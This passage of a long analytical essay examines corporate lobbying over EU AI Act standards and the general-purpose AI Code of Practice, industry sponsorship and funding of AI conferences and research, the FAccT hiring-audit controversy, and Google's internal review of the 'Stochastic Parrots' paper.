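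But Gornet explains weak standards differently from the campaigners. She argues that standards bodies are "playing it safe". To set a limit on bias, a committee must decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and its technical specialists, under pressure to deliver quickly, were confused about how to handle ethics and fundamental rights. They could avoid the decision by writing in general terms. Gornet warned that the main standard then planned, on the trustworthiness of AI, might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. That result would suit a vendor that dislikes an 80% limit, even if the vendor had done nothing to bring it about.

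Gornet attributes part of the problem to the range of products that each standard must cover. She proposes writing standards for particular uses instead, which would make a numerical limit for recruitment easier to justify. It would also be easier to find out who objected to the limit and why, because a committee working only on recruitment could no longer reject it as unsuitable for other products.

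The standards are also late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. By late October 2026, only EN 18286 had become a harmonised standard, and the rest were still in development.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 can't explain most of these delays, because the standard it held up, on quality management, was the first to be finished. A shortage of active experts, difficulty reaching consensus and the novelty of writing technical rules about rights probably contributed more. Companies may have slowed the other standards too, but nobody has published evidence of this as specific as the account of that dispute.

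The lateness of the standards, whatever its cause, has delayed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk systems should apply only once standards and other support were available, as ETUC explained. The Council of the EU (2026) approved the final amendment on 29 June, which uses fixed dates instead. It postpones the duties for hiring software by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

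The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late standards as one reason for the change, along with slow preparations by national authorities. Critics blame lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the positions of large technology companies, article by article. A match shows that the companies got something they wanted, but not that they caused the postponement, because the standards really were missing and small firms also faced duties they had no agreed way to meet. The fixed dates at least protect better against deliberate delay than the Commission's proposal, under which anyone who slowed the committee would also have postponed the law.

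### The Code of Practice, draft by draft

No harmonised standards exist for general-purpose AI models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Providers of these models can follow the Code of Practice instead. The Commission presents it as a practical way to show compliance, though it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the code, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text appeared in July 2025.

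The Code's strictest rules concern "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers posed by the most advanced models. Providers must assess some of these risks for every such model and can decide whether others apply.

| Subject | First two drafts | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Large-scale discrimination is on the mandatory list | Moves to a list of risks for "potential consideration" | Stays off the mandatory list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for further systemic risks |
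| Loss of control | Mandatory (the second draft calls it loss of human oversight) | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Outside evaluation | Independent experts help to assess risks | Required before release, with exceptions | Required, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe or where no qualified evaluator can be found |
| Copyright | Providers check datasets bought from others | Providers make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about those datasets | The clause on such datasets disappears; providers must install safeguards against infringing output |

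The change on discrimination is the best documented. For their investigation *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" become an optional risk. The third draft made that change, so a provider would have to assess discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, objected that providers would decide what was foreseeable.

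The companies also had good access to the drafters, who held workshops for model providers. Fifteen American companies received invitations, nearly half of the total. The other 350 or so organisations took part in larger meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered, but could not unmute themselves or write comments. According to the investigators' sources, these organisations never received the promised minutes of the providers' workshops. The drafters held one workshop for civil society, after the third draft, and told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

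Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunities. The separate workshops make the claim of equal opportunity difficult to accept, though they can be defended because providers know how their models work and would have to carry out the measures. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers, which was true of the headcount.

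The investigators also criticised the consultants who supported the drafting. Wavestone, the lead firm, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024 while it was working on the Code. A second firm belonged to Accenture, a partner of several model providers, and the third, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. Summarising thousands of comments can influence which ones the drafters notice, but the investigators found no case of a consultant altering a summary to suit a client. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

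### Why the drafters may have agreed

For discrimination, the published documents establish access, preference, action and change. Dependence is less certain, because the drafters also had a legal reason to make the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one *specific* to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Smaller and older models also discriminate, so a careful lawyer could conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk under the Act. Bengio and another chair, Nuria Oliver, had written that providers should mitigate risks they are "uniquely placed to address". Only a model's developer can do much about its tendency to escape control, whereas an employer or a hiring vendor can test for bias in its own use of the model.

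This reason has two weaknesses. The Act's definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the mandatory list. They had kept it there in two drafts, and the definition did not change between December and March. In that time the drafters received comments, including the companies', and the Commission became much keener on deregulation. In February 2025 the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The companies' papers may have persuaded the drafters on the law, or the drafters may have been responding to the Commission. Commercial pressure seems likely to have contributed either way, though a consumer group making the same legal argument might conceivably have got the same result.

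Companies could also refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google hinted that it might stay out. "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke," a civil society representative told the investigators. The drafters therefore had a reason to make concessions to secure signatures, even if they found the companies' arguments weak. Companies have less of this leverage in a standards committee, which can formally vote to publish a text that some of them dislike.

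Companies did not get everything they wanted by threatening not to sign the Code. Meta refused to sign the final version, while Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Industry also resisted outside evaluation, according to a non-profit representative, but the final Code requires it. The exceptions are significant, since a provider can release a model without an outside evaluation if it searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator. Still, the requirement's survival suggests that no company had full control of the text.

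The copyright rules met the fiercest resistance. The same representative said that the opposition to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter in a paper. Google and Microsoft objected that checking datasets and proving lawful access would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft accommodated much of this, and the final text dropped the clause on datasets obtained from others. However, the final text was firmer about what models produce, requiring safeguards where the third draft had asked only for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. Unlike the other subjects, copyright set one industry's lobbying against another's, because publishers and authors also have money at stake. The loss of a copyright clause therefore doesn't mean that commercial interests prevailed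 over ethical ones.

Some AI companies did not share the others' complaints. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. The US government joined the lobbying with a letter criticising the Code. Reports of the letter appeared in late April 2025, so it probably came too late to affect the third draft, although Washington's hostility to EU technology rules was already well known.

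Civil society organisations had less success. They sent an open letter to Virkkunen protesting that the third draft made protections for fundamental rights voluntary, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern". Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others stayed because they feared the text would get even weaker without them, though one admitted that their presence allowed the Commission to claim their approval. The final Code does require providers to consider risks to fundamental rights, perhaps partly because of these protests, but the provider still decides whether a particular model's discrimination counts as systemic.

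### Did bias fare worse than existential risk?

The Code of Practice dropped discrimination from its mandatory list but kept loss of control on it through every draft. The investigators published no company paper asking to remove loss of control. One likely reason it stayed is that it added little cost, because the leading developers had already promised to test for catastrophic risks under their own safety frameworks. Another is that Bengio helped draft the Code. He is one of the best-known scientists to warn about losing control of AI, and would presumably have defended that part of the text whatever companies wanted.

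The 2019 guidelines had the opposite result. Non-discrimination was one of the ten requirements in the published draft, while long-term risks ended up in a footnote. Academics who found such risks fanciful did at least some of the filtering. Opinion had changed a great deal by 2025, after ChatGPT and public warnings from leading scientists and company heads. If companies consistently promoted existential risk to displace bias, one would expect some sign of it in 2019, when industry supplied about half of the expert group.

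Companies most strongly opposed the parts of the Code that exposed them to immediate expense or legal liability, and copyright exposed them to more of this than bias or loss of control did. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on loss of control, and rejected the chapters on copyright and transparency.

European law also treats discrimination and loss of control differently outside the Code. The AI Act's duties on bias, and JTC 21's planned standard for them, cover hiring software whatever the Code says, but no harmonised standard deals with loss of control. Supporters of the change could therefore argue that it left discrimination to the businesses best able to detect it, but those businesses' duties have since been postponed to December 2027. Until then, a hiring vendor may build on a general-purpose model whose developer never tested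 it for discrimination, and the AI Act does not require the vendor to test it either.

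## Do sponsors and funders shape what AI conferences publish?

Academic researchers can test a model for discrimination even if its developer and the hiring vendor do not. But they may need a company's money or permission, and may present the results at a conference that the same company sponsors. Commercial interests could therefore filter research twice, first when funders choose which studies to support and again when a conference chooses which papers to accept. Researchers have measured the funding and personal ties in some detail, but they know much less about whether either changes what conferences publish.

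### Companies as sponsors and authors

*Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (Wang, 2026) records who sponsored 172 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. All but four had corporate sponsors at some point, and 3,474 corporations provided 19,124 sponsorships. Fewer than 20% of those corporations provided 80% of the sponsorships. More than 100 companies sponsored CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2017. Sponsorship dipped between 2020 and 2024, perhaps because many conferences moved online during the pandemic and had less to offer sponsors.

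These figures establish that sponsors have access to conferences, but they don't test whether sponsors influence the content. Wang counted sponsorships, not dollars, and did not examine which papers the conferences accepted or rejected. Companies also tended to sponsor conferences that academics already rated highly, and showed little interest in the theory of computation. If a heavily sponsored conference publishes a lot of commercially useful research, the research may have attracted the sponsors.

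Some conferences depend on money from sponsors. The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, thanked sponsors including Meta, Apple and Alibaba Cloud, and wrote that the conference "could not take place" without its sponsors.

Company researchers also write many of the papers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked author affiliations on 58,687 papers about language processing. About 28% had at least one company author, and by 2024 more than a third did. Fewer than 3% had only company authors, so most papers with a company author were collaborations with researchers from outside industry. Company authors appeared on 32% of papers at ACL but 18% at workshops, a gap that might reflect the quality of their work, the organisers' preferences, or both.

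Authors' listed affiliations don't reveal every tie to industry. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) searched 10,772 papers from CVPR and two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Among papers whose authors gave only academic affiliations, 15–20% named a company in their acknowledgements. Some of those authors may only have been thanking a company researcher for advice. Still, only three of the 10,772 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement.

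### Does company funding bring more attention?

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. It uses the acknowledgements to identify 4,801 papers with company funding, 25,190 with only public or non-profit funding, and 19,820 with none. Some authors forget to name a funder, and companies often give computing power or data instead of money, so the count of company-funded papers is probably too low. The sample leaves out NeurIPS because its source database did not include that conference.

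To compare groups of different sizes, they devised the Citation Preference Ratio, which divides the citations a group receives by the number it would receive if citations were proportional to the number of papers. For example, if ten of 100 papers have company funding and all 100 together receive 1,000 citations, the expected number for the company-funded papers is 100. If they receive 130, their ratio is 1.3. A ratio below 1 means that researchers cite the group less than its size would suggest.

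The ratio for company-funded papers rose above 1 in 2021. Papers with no acknowledged funding had a higher ratio until 2022, though it was falling. Company-funded papers led more clearly in plain citation counts, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with no acknowledged funding.

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% and 2% for the other groups, but their measure seems to penalise large groups. They seem to have divided each group's h5-index by its number of papers. The index is the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. Four papers with four citations each have an index of 4, which is 100% of the group, while eight such papers have the same index, which is 50% of the group. The group with public or non-profit funding was five times the size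 of the company-funded one.

They also found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and took this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations. That share is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is under 2%.

The finding on insularity has a similar problem. In company-funded papers, the share of references to other company-funded papers was about two percentage points higher than the average across the three groups. But the other two groups cited their own papers even more disproportionately, so by this measure academics without company money are more insular.

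Company-funded papers might attract citations for several ordinary reasons. Companies publish software that other researchers use and cite, such as Meta's PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. They can also pay for larger experiments. And they choose whom to fund; Hagendorff and Meding point to research showing that already successful academics are more likely to have industry partners. The citation study included only papers that had passed peer review, so it can't show whether a conference rejected work that companies disliked.

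### Ethics research and the comparison with tobacco

The argument that company money distorts AI ethics in particular owes much to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares large technology companies with tobacco companies. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies promised to cooperate with public-health researchers and created a council to fund research. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. Historians can describe this filtering at the funding stage in detail because lawsuits exposed the industry's internal documents.

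Abdalla and Abdalla looked for parallels in how 14 large technology companies funded universities, academics and conferences. According to the New Statesman (2021), 58% of the North American AI ethics academics in the study looked to such companies for money. At least two of the companies had bought the most expensive NeurIPS sponsorship every year since 2015. All but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, at one of the companies, and the exception featured the heads of AI at four large banks. Google sponsored FAccT, the main conference on AI bias and ethics, in each of the three years Abdalla and Abdalla checked.

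Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge the limits of the comparison with tobacco companies. They use it partly as a guide to what to look for and partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction" that will make readers more critical. The second purpose is persuasive and adds no evidence. They claim that funding distorts research whatever the funder intends. They do not claim that technology companies intend to influence academics, because nobody has obtained documents like those from the tobacco lawsuits. However, their percentages count financial ties, and an academic with a Google grant may still criticise Google. The industries also differ, since AI companies need AI research to build their products and would pay for much of it even if they faced no criticism.

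*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) later found similar ties in a neighbouring field, using a stricter method. It examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, collaboration with their staff, or employment there, and counted only ties recent enough for the journal to require disclosure. It found such ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of them. Editors with similar ties handled 35% of the articles that had an academic editor. These figures are probably underestimates, because a check of editors' CVs showed that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which the editors received company funding.

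They also found that company ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation, and less common in research on how platforms behave. A social media company might well prefer the first subject, because it directs attention to users and away from the product. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the money caused the difference. Independent academics may have chosen work on networks because it required less help from companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) stresses that the industry facing possible regulation also controls the data researchers need, so a company can influence what they study without giving anyone a grant.

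### What values do AI papers express?

Another way to look for commercial influence is to examine the merits researchers claim for their work. Abeba Birhane, who later co-wrote the list of 27 capture mechanisms, did this with colleagues for 100 highly cited papers presented at NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They coded more than 3,500 sentences by the value each one promoted, according to her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). Two people coded 40% of the papers, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that in an early version of the study, performance was the most common value and appeared in 87% of the papers.

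Companies want better-performing models, but so do most academics who build them. Attributing the emphasis on performance to companies would require comparing papers with and without company money. A later project, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), extended this kind of analysis to other areas of computer science and used software to label the values. It left the link between values and funding sources for future work.

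The existing comparisons are mildly reassuring about companies. Hagendorff and Meding counted terms related to social impact and found that company papers did not lag behind academic ones. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compared how often company and academic papers at AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 documented the details others need to repeat an experiment, and found neither group systematically better. These results weigh against the idea that company research is careless or indifferent to society. They do not show whether companies avoid particular questions, because a team can document its experiments well without studying its employer's riskiest product.

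### The hiring audit at FAccT

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* that companies use the conference to certify their commitment to ethics. FAccT publishes company-funded studies alongside critical ones, which gives both the same authority. Its organisers include company researchers but few people from activist or civil rights groups. In their view, this steers the conference towards technical fixes and away from asking whether anyone should use a system at all.

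Their main example is a paper that FAccT accepted in 2021. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited software from Pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on tasks resembling IQ test questions. The software predicts how closely an applicant resembles an employer's successful staff. The auditors found that it met the four-fifths (80%) ratio. Pymetrics funded the university's team, gave it access to the source code and set the criteria for the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive.

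Young and colleagues object to several parts of this arrangement. The auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness and did not discuss how the software might help employers defend themselves against discrimination claims. Reviewers did not see the authors' names and may not have known that Pymetrics had paid for the audit, because FAccT did not then require authors to fully disclose their funding during review. Wilson sat on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

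The auditors do not appear to have published a separate reply, but their paper had already addressed independence. It disclosed the funding and the limits on the audit's scope, and described the work as done at arm's length. It stated that Pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not "materially author nor alter any audit methods or results". Without the company's involvement, outsiders could not have inspected the code.

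Nobody has shown that the audit's result was wrong, and Young and colleagues acknowledge that a different arrangement might have produced the same one. Their stronger point is that the team would probably not have submitted a paper in which the product failed, which is plausible but speculative. The case shows how a company can use a conference's reputation as advertising, but it doesn't show a conference rejecting an unwelcome finding. FAccT accepted Young and colleagues' paper criticizing the conference.

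The case also suggests that not every vendor would fight an 80% limit. Pymetrics had calibrated its software to meet this four-fifths ratio. If the ratio became binding, the company would have little to change, while a rival whose software scored 0.67 would have to rebuild its product. A conference paper confirming that Pymetrics passed would then be even more valuable to the company.

Some of the conference's participants shared the worry about companies. In an anonymous survey of 60 authors, reviewers and organisers for *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one respondent wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". The survey is useful testimony about self-censorship, but the passage doesn't identify a question that anyone dropped.

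### How FAccT chooses its sponsors

In early 2021, FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship of that year's conference after the departures of the two leaders of Google's ethical AI team. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* reports that the Executive Committee thought Google's sponsorship would not be in the community's best interests. The organisers had been under pressure to respond, according to Inside Higher Ed. In May, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that support under-represented researchers, said they had concerns about continuing their sponsorship relationship with Google.

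Despite the suspension, Young and colleagues' list of 2021 sponsors includes DeepMind, a separate company with the same parent as Google. In 2022, FAccT's Steering Committee voted to reject Google and Meta, but DeepMind still contributed $75,000. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, took the votes as a sign that the committee might reject only companies in recent public controversies and not others much like them.

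The Executive Committee had commissioned their review after members complained about sponsorship. It contains the best published figures on how much a conference on AI ethics depends on companies. In 2022 FAccT received $775,000, of which $365,000 came from sponsors. Companies gave $260,000 of the sponsorship money, or 71%, and foundations gave the rest. FAccT could afford to refuse Google, since losing one $75,000 sponsor would have cut its income by about a tenth, but it could not afford to refuse every company, which would have cut its income by a third.

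Sponsorship also helped people whom companies have no obvious reason to favour. FAccT spent $190,000 on travel and accessibility grants and $80,000 on a diversity scheme and a community speaker. Registration fees raised only $187,000, while the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and the fee to its parent association, the ACM, cost $336,500 according to the itemised accounts (the review's text gives $386,500). Without sponsors, FAccT would have had to find other donors or charge more, which could have excluded students and campaigners.

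Barocas and Hildebrandt saw arguments for taking company money, including that it works as a kind of tax on the firms that cause many of the problems the conference studies. Foundations are not fully independent either, since many get their money from technology fortunes or invest in the same companies. An academic conference that relies on foundations may also compete for grants with civil society groups that need them more.

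The review disclosed conflicts of interest among the people choosing sponsors. Two of the six Executive Committee members and 18 of the 72 Steering Committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor FAccT. Seven of the 18 had ties to Microsoft, including Barocas, who acknowledged the conflict. This casts some doubt on the votes against Google and Meta, because people with ties to their competitors could vote. Their objections may have been sincere, but a rule barring them from voting would have removed the doubt.

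FAccT has adopted some of the review's ideas, as a comparison with FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* in its August 2026 form shows.

| Subject | Proposal in the 2023 review | Policy in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | State that accepting money does not endorse the sponsor | Contains this statement |
| Largest sponsor | No more than 20% of all sponsorship | Mentions no cap |
| Votes on sponsors | Exclude members tied to the sponsor or its direct competitors | Does not mention this exclusion |
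| Budget | Publish it online, with each sponsor's contribution | Organisers share it at a meeting and later in the conference's online chat |

The other safeguards are fairly strict. Sponsors have no say over papers, speakers, prizes or committees, and can't choose how FAccT spends their money. Reviewers and authors don't know one another's names. If two Steering Committee members object to a sponsor, the whole committee votes. For $75,000, a sponsor gets public thanks, its logo at the venue, eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. Access to potential recruits is probably worth more to a company than the logo. That access could also make a young researcher hesitate to criticise a possible employer, which rules about paper selection can't prevent.

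These rules also don't stop a sponsor's employees from helping to run the conference. Microsoft's *FAccT 2024* announces the company's support for that year's event and lists one of its researchers as a programme chair. Nothing suggests that she favoured her employer. Both FAccT sponsorship chairs in 2026 worked at universities.

The large machine-learning conferences are harder to compare because the best evidence is from 2023 and their policies may have changed since. Barocas and Hildebrandt found that NeurIPS had published guidelines for sponsors and that ACL had adapted its policy from FAccT's, but they could find no sponsorship policy at ICML. Without one, ICML's organisers might still have refused a sponsor who asked for a favour, but they would have had no published rule to cite.

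### What a measured sponsorship effect looks like

Medicine offers a better model for testing influence than any of these AI studies. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, examined industry sponsorship and research outcomes. Bosten and Kleinberg cite it as evidence that studies with drug-company money tend to favour the company. They also cite nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as studies without industry money to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

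Reviewers can test for funding bias by comparing how often company-funded and independent studies favour the company's product. Suppose 80 of 100 company-funded drug trials do, compared with 60 of 100 independent trials. The company-funded trials are then about 1.33 times as likely to be favourable. Reviewers also have to check whether the two groups studied similar drugs, because companies might pay for trials of the most promising ones. Young and colleagues note that sponsored medical studies can be methodologically rigorous. The bias can come from which results are published and how authors interpret them. So the finding that company and academic AI papers are equally well documented doesn't settle whether funders shape what AI conferences publish.

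This comparison is possible with audits of commercial products, because the vendor clearly prefers to pass. Most AI papers don't allow it, since a new training method is neither good nor bad news for the company that paid for it. A researcher could collect every audit submitted to several conferences, including rejected ones. Two people who weren't told who wrote or funded the audits would judge whether each one favoured the vendor. The researcher would then compare audits that the vendor paid for with independent audits of similar products. The researcher would need to check CVs as well as disclosures to identify the funding, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that public records miss a lot.

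This would measure the effect of funding on conclusions. To measure the effect of sponsorship on acceptance, the researcher could use changes in sponsorship from year to year. Suppose company A sponsors a conference in some years but not others, and the conference receives 100 papers in each of the groups below. The numbers are invented.

| | Accepted papers critical of A | Accepted papers critical of companies that never sponsor |
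|---|---|---|
| Years when A sponsors | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Years when A does not | 29 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

If, when company A sponsors the conference, the acceptance rate for papers critical of A is 10 percentage points lower than for papers critical of other companies, but only 2 points lower when A doesn't sponsor, the estimated effect of sponsorship is a drop of 8 points. Comparing with other companies accounts for years in which the conference became more selective in general. The researcher would also have to check that the papers were of similar quality, perhaps by asking new reviewers to score them with the company's name removed.

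Sponsor changes made for routine reasons, such as a cut in a marketing budget, would give a cleaner test of sponsor influence than FAccT's suspension of Google's sponsorship. The events that led to the suspension probably also changed how many people wrote papers about Google and how reviewers felt about those papers.

The test would need a lot of papers. Even the simpler task of distinguishing a 20% acceptance rate from a 30% one takes about 290 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. FAccT (2026) counted a record 985 full submissions in a post about its review process, but only some would have criticised a named company, so a researcher would have to combine several years and conferences. The organisers would also have to release confidential submissions and reviews, or let a trusted outsider analyse them. FAccT's move in 2026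 to OpenReview, a platform that handles submissions and reviews, should make the records easier to assemble.

Organisers could also run an experiment, which would need fewer records, by asking volunteer reviewers to judge two versions of the same invented paper. One version would report that a sponsor's product discriminates, and the other would report the same about the product of a company that doesn't sponsor the conference. If reviewers scored both versions alike, sponsorship probably has little effect on their judgement, though it could still affect the organisers who make the final decisions.

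Neither approach would find an audit that nobody submitted. Finding one would require auditors to register their plans before testing a product, as researchers do with many drug trials. If vendors funded 20 registered audits and only 12 were published, someone could ask what happened to the other eight, and whether independent auditors had abandoned as many of theirs.

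## What companies stop before their researchers submit it

Large AI companies generally require their staff to get permission before publishing any research, and they seldom explain a refusal in public. If an employee audits her company's hiring software and finds a bad result, the company can refuse to let her submit the paper. It may struggle to keep the same result private if it paid a university to do the audit.

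### How internal publication review works

Suppose the employee finds a selection ratio of 0.67 and writes a paper recommending the 80% limit. Before she can send it to FAccT, lawyers check it for trade secrets and for inventions the company might patent, since publishing too early can forfeit patent rights in many countries. Privacy staff check that readers can't identify any applicants. Security staff may ask her to leave out details that would help people cheat the software. A senior scientist may also look for mistakes that would embarrass both her and the company.

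These are good reasons to have a review. But the review also lets the company stop the paper because a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it, and an outsider can rarely tell why the company stopped it. The ratio of 0.67 is both confidential business information and evidence of possible discrimination, so a lawyer who blocks the paper to protect trade secrets may be sincere.

Studies of published work can't detect the papers that companies block. For example, a company's researchers might complete 100 studies of its products, 60 with favourable results and 40 with damaging ones, and its reviewers might approve 57 of the favourable papers and 20 of the damaging ones. Damaging results would then make up 26% of the 77 papers submitted to conferences, compared with 40% of the completed studies. A conference that treats every submission fairly will preserve this distortion, and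 its acceptance rates won't reveal it. Nor can the published papers show that a distortion exists, because a company with better products might have the same 26% share without blocking any papers. Measuring the filtering would require the company's records of what it refused, but most of the available evidence comes from leaks and former employees.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In autumn 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with four Google colleagues and outside researchers, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The title compared large language models, which learn from huge collections of writing to produce text, to "stochastic parrots" that repeat patterns of words without understanding them. Google already used such a model in its search engine.

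MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the draft, which reviewed earlier research and set out four risks:

- Training uses a lot of energy. By one earlier estimate, producing a single model with an especially demanding method emitted as much carbon dioxide as five American cars do over their lifetimes.
- The training text contains racist and sexist language, and there is too much of it for anyone to check properly.
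- Companies put research effort into ever larger models instead of ones that might understand language or need less data.
- Fluent text can mislead people. Facebook once mistranslated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and the police arrested him.

Gebru told Google's publicity and policy staff about the idea before writing the paper. Vice reports that she submitted it for internal review on 7 October and that Google approved it the next day. She also sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In the second half of November, her manager's manager told her to retract it by the 27th. Gebru answered the criticisms in writing and received the same order again. She described the order in an email to colleagues. Platformer published the email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, along with the reply from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's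 AI research.

She then told Google her conditions for staying, including learning who had reviewed the paper and exactly what they had said. On 2 December she announced that the company had forced her out. The two sides agree that someone at Google approved the paper and senior managers later rejected it, but disagree about most of the rest.

| Question | Google's account | Accounts from Gebru and her supporters |
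|---|---|---|
| How did she leave? | She said she would resign unless Google met her conditions, and Google accepted | She asked to discuss a leaving date after her holiday, and Google dismissed her at once over her email to colleagues |
| Did the authors follow the process? | They gave one day's notice before the deadline, and Google requires two weeks | The publicity and policy staff had known for two months, and a protest letter cited data on earlier reviews to dispute the two-week rule |
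| Was the paper good enough? | It ignored newer research on saving energy and reducing bias | The draft had 128 references and mentioned research on both, but judged it insufficient |
| Did Google explain its decision? | It told the authors why the paper fell short | A manager offered only to read her a confidential document, without naming who wrote it |

Google's scientific objection had some merit. In 2021 a team that included Dean calculated that the five-car estimate was 88 times too high for a company with Google's equipment, although Gebru's team could not have cited that calculation in 2020. But missing references are a reason to revise a paper, and Bender said she was open to adding more. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Dean wrote that the gaps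 made Google uncomfortable "putting Google affiliation on it", according to The Jakarta Post (2020). That would explain why Google might ask to have its employees' names removed, but not why it ordered the paper retracted.

Google therefore had access to the paper and acted to stop it. Its motive is less certain. The company depended commercially on the technology the paper criticised, but nobody has published an internal message that gives this as the reason.

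FAccT published the paper in March 2021, the same month it suspended Google's sponsorship. The published version lists four authors, including Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to the acknowledgements, an employer had required some authors to remove their names. Google failed to suppress the argument, and the dispute probably brought it many more readers, but the company kept some of its employees from taking public credit.

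Google locked Mitchell, who had publicly supported Gebru, out of its network in January 2021 (Kahn, 2021, *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*) and fired her in February. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, partly by removing confidential documents and employees' private data (Times Higher Education, 2021, *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts' exit*). Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a petition supporting Gebru. Some outside scientists refused to review Google's papers until it changed its position on her (VentureBeat, 2020). Google reviewed what had happened and reportedly changed its publication policies.

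The paper survived largely because some of its authors didn't work for Google. Bender, a tenured professor, could keep it at the conference, while an all-Google team would have had to obey or resign. Many company researchers have a similar safeguard. In Bosten and Kleinberg's sample of language-processing papers, about nine in ten papers with a company author also had an outside one. But outside authors may be less free to publish if they have signed a confidentiality agreement or need the company's data. The parrots paper required no data from Google.

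### Requests about tone

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) that Google had recently tightened its reviews of research papers. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and publicity teams before pursuing "sensitive topics" such as facial analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

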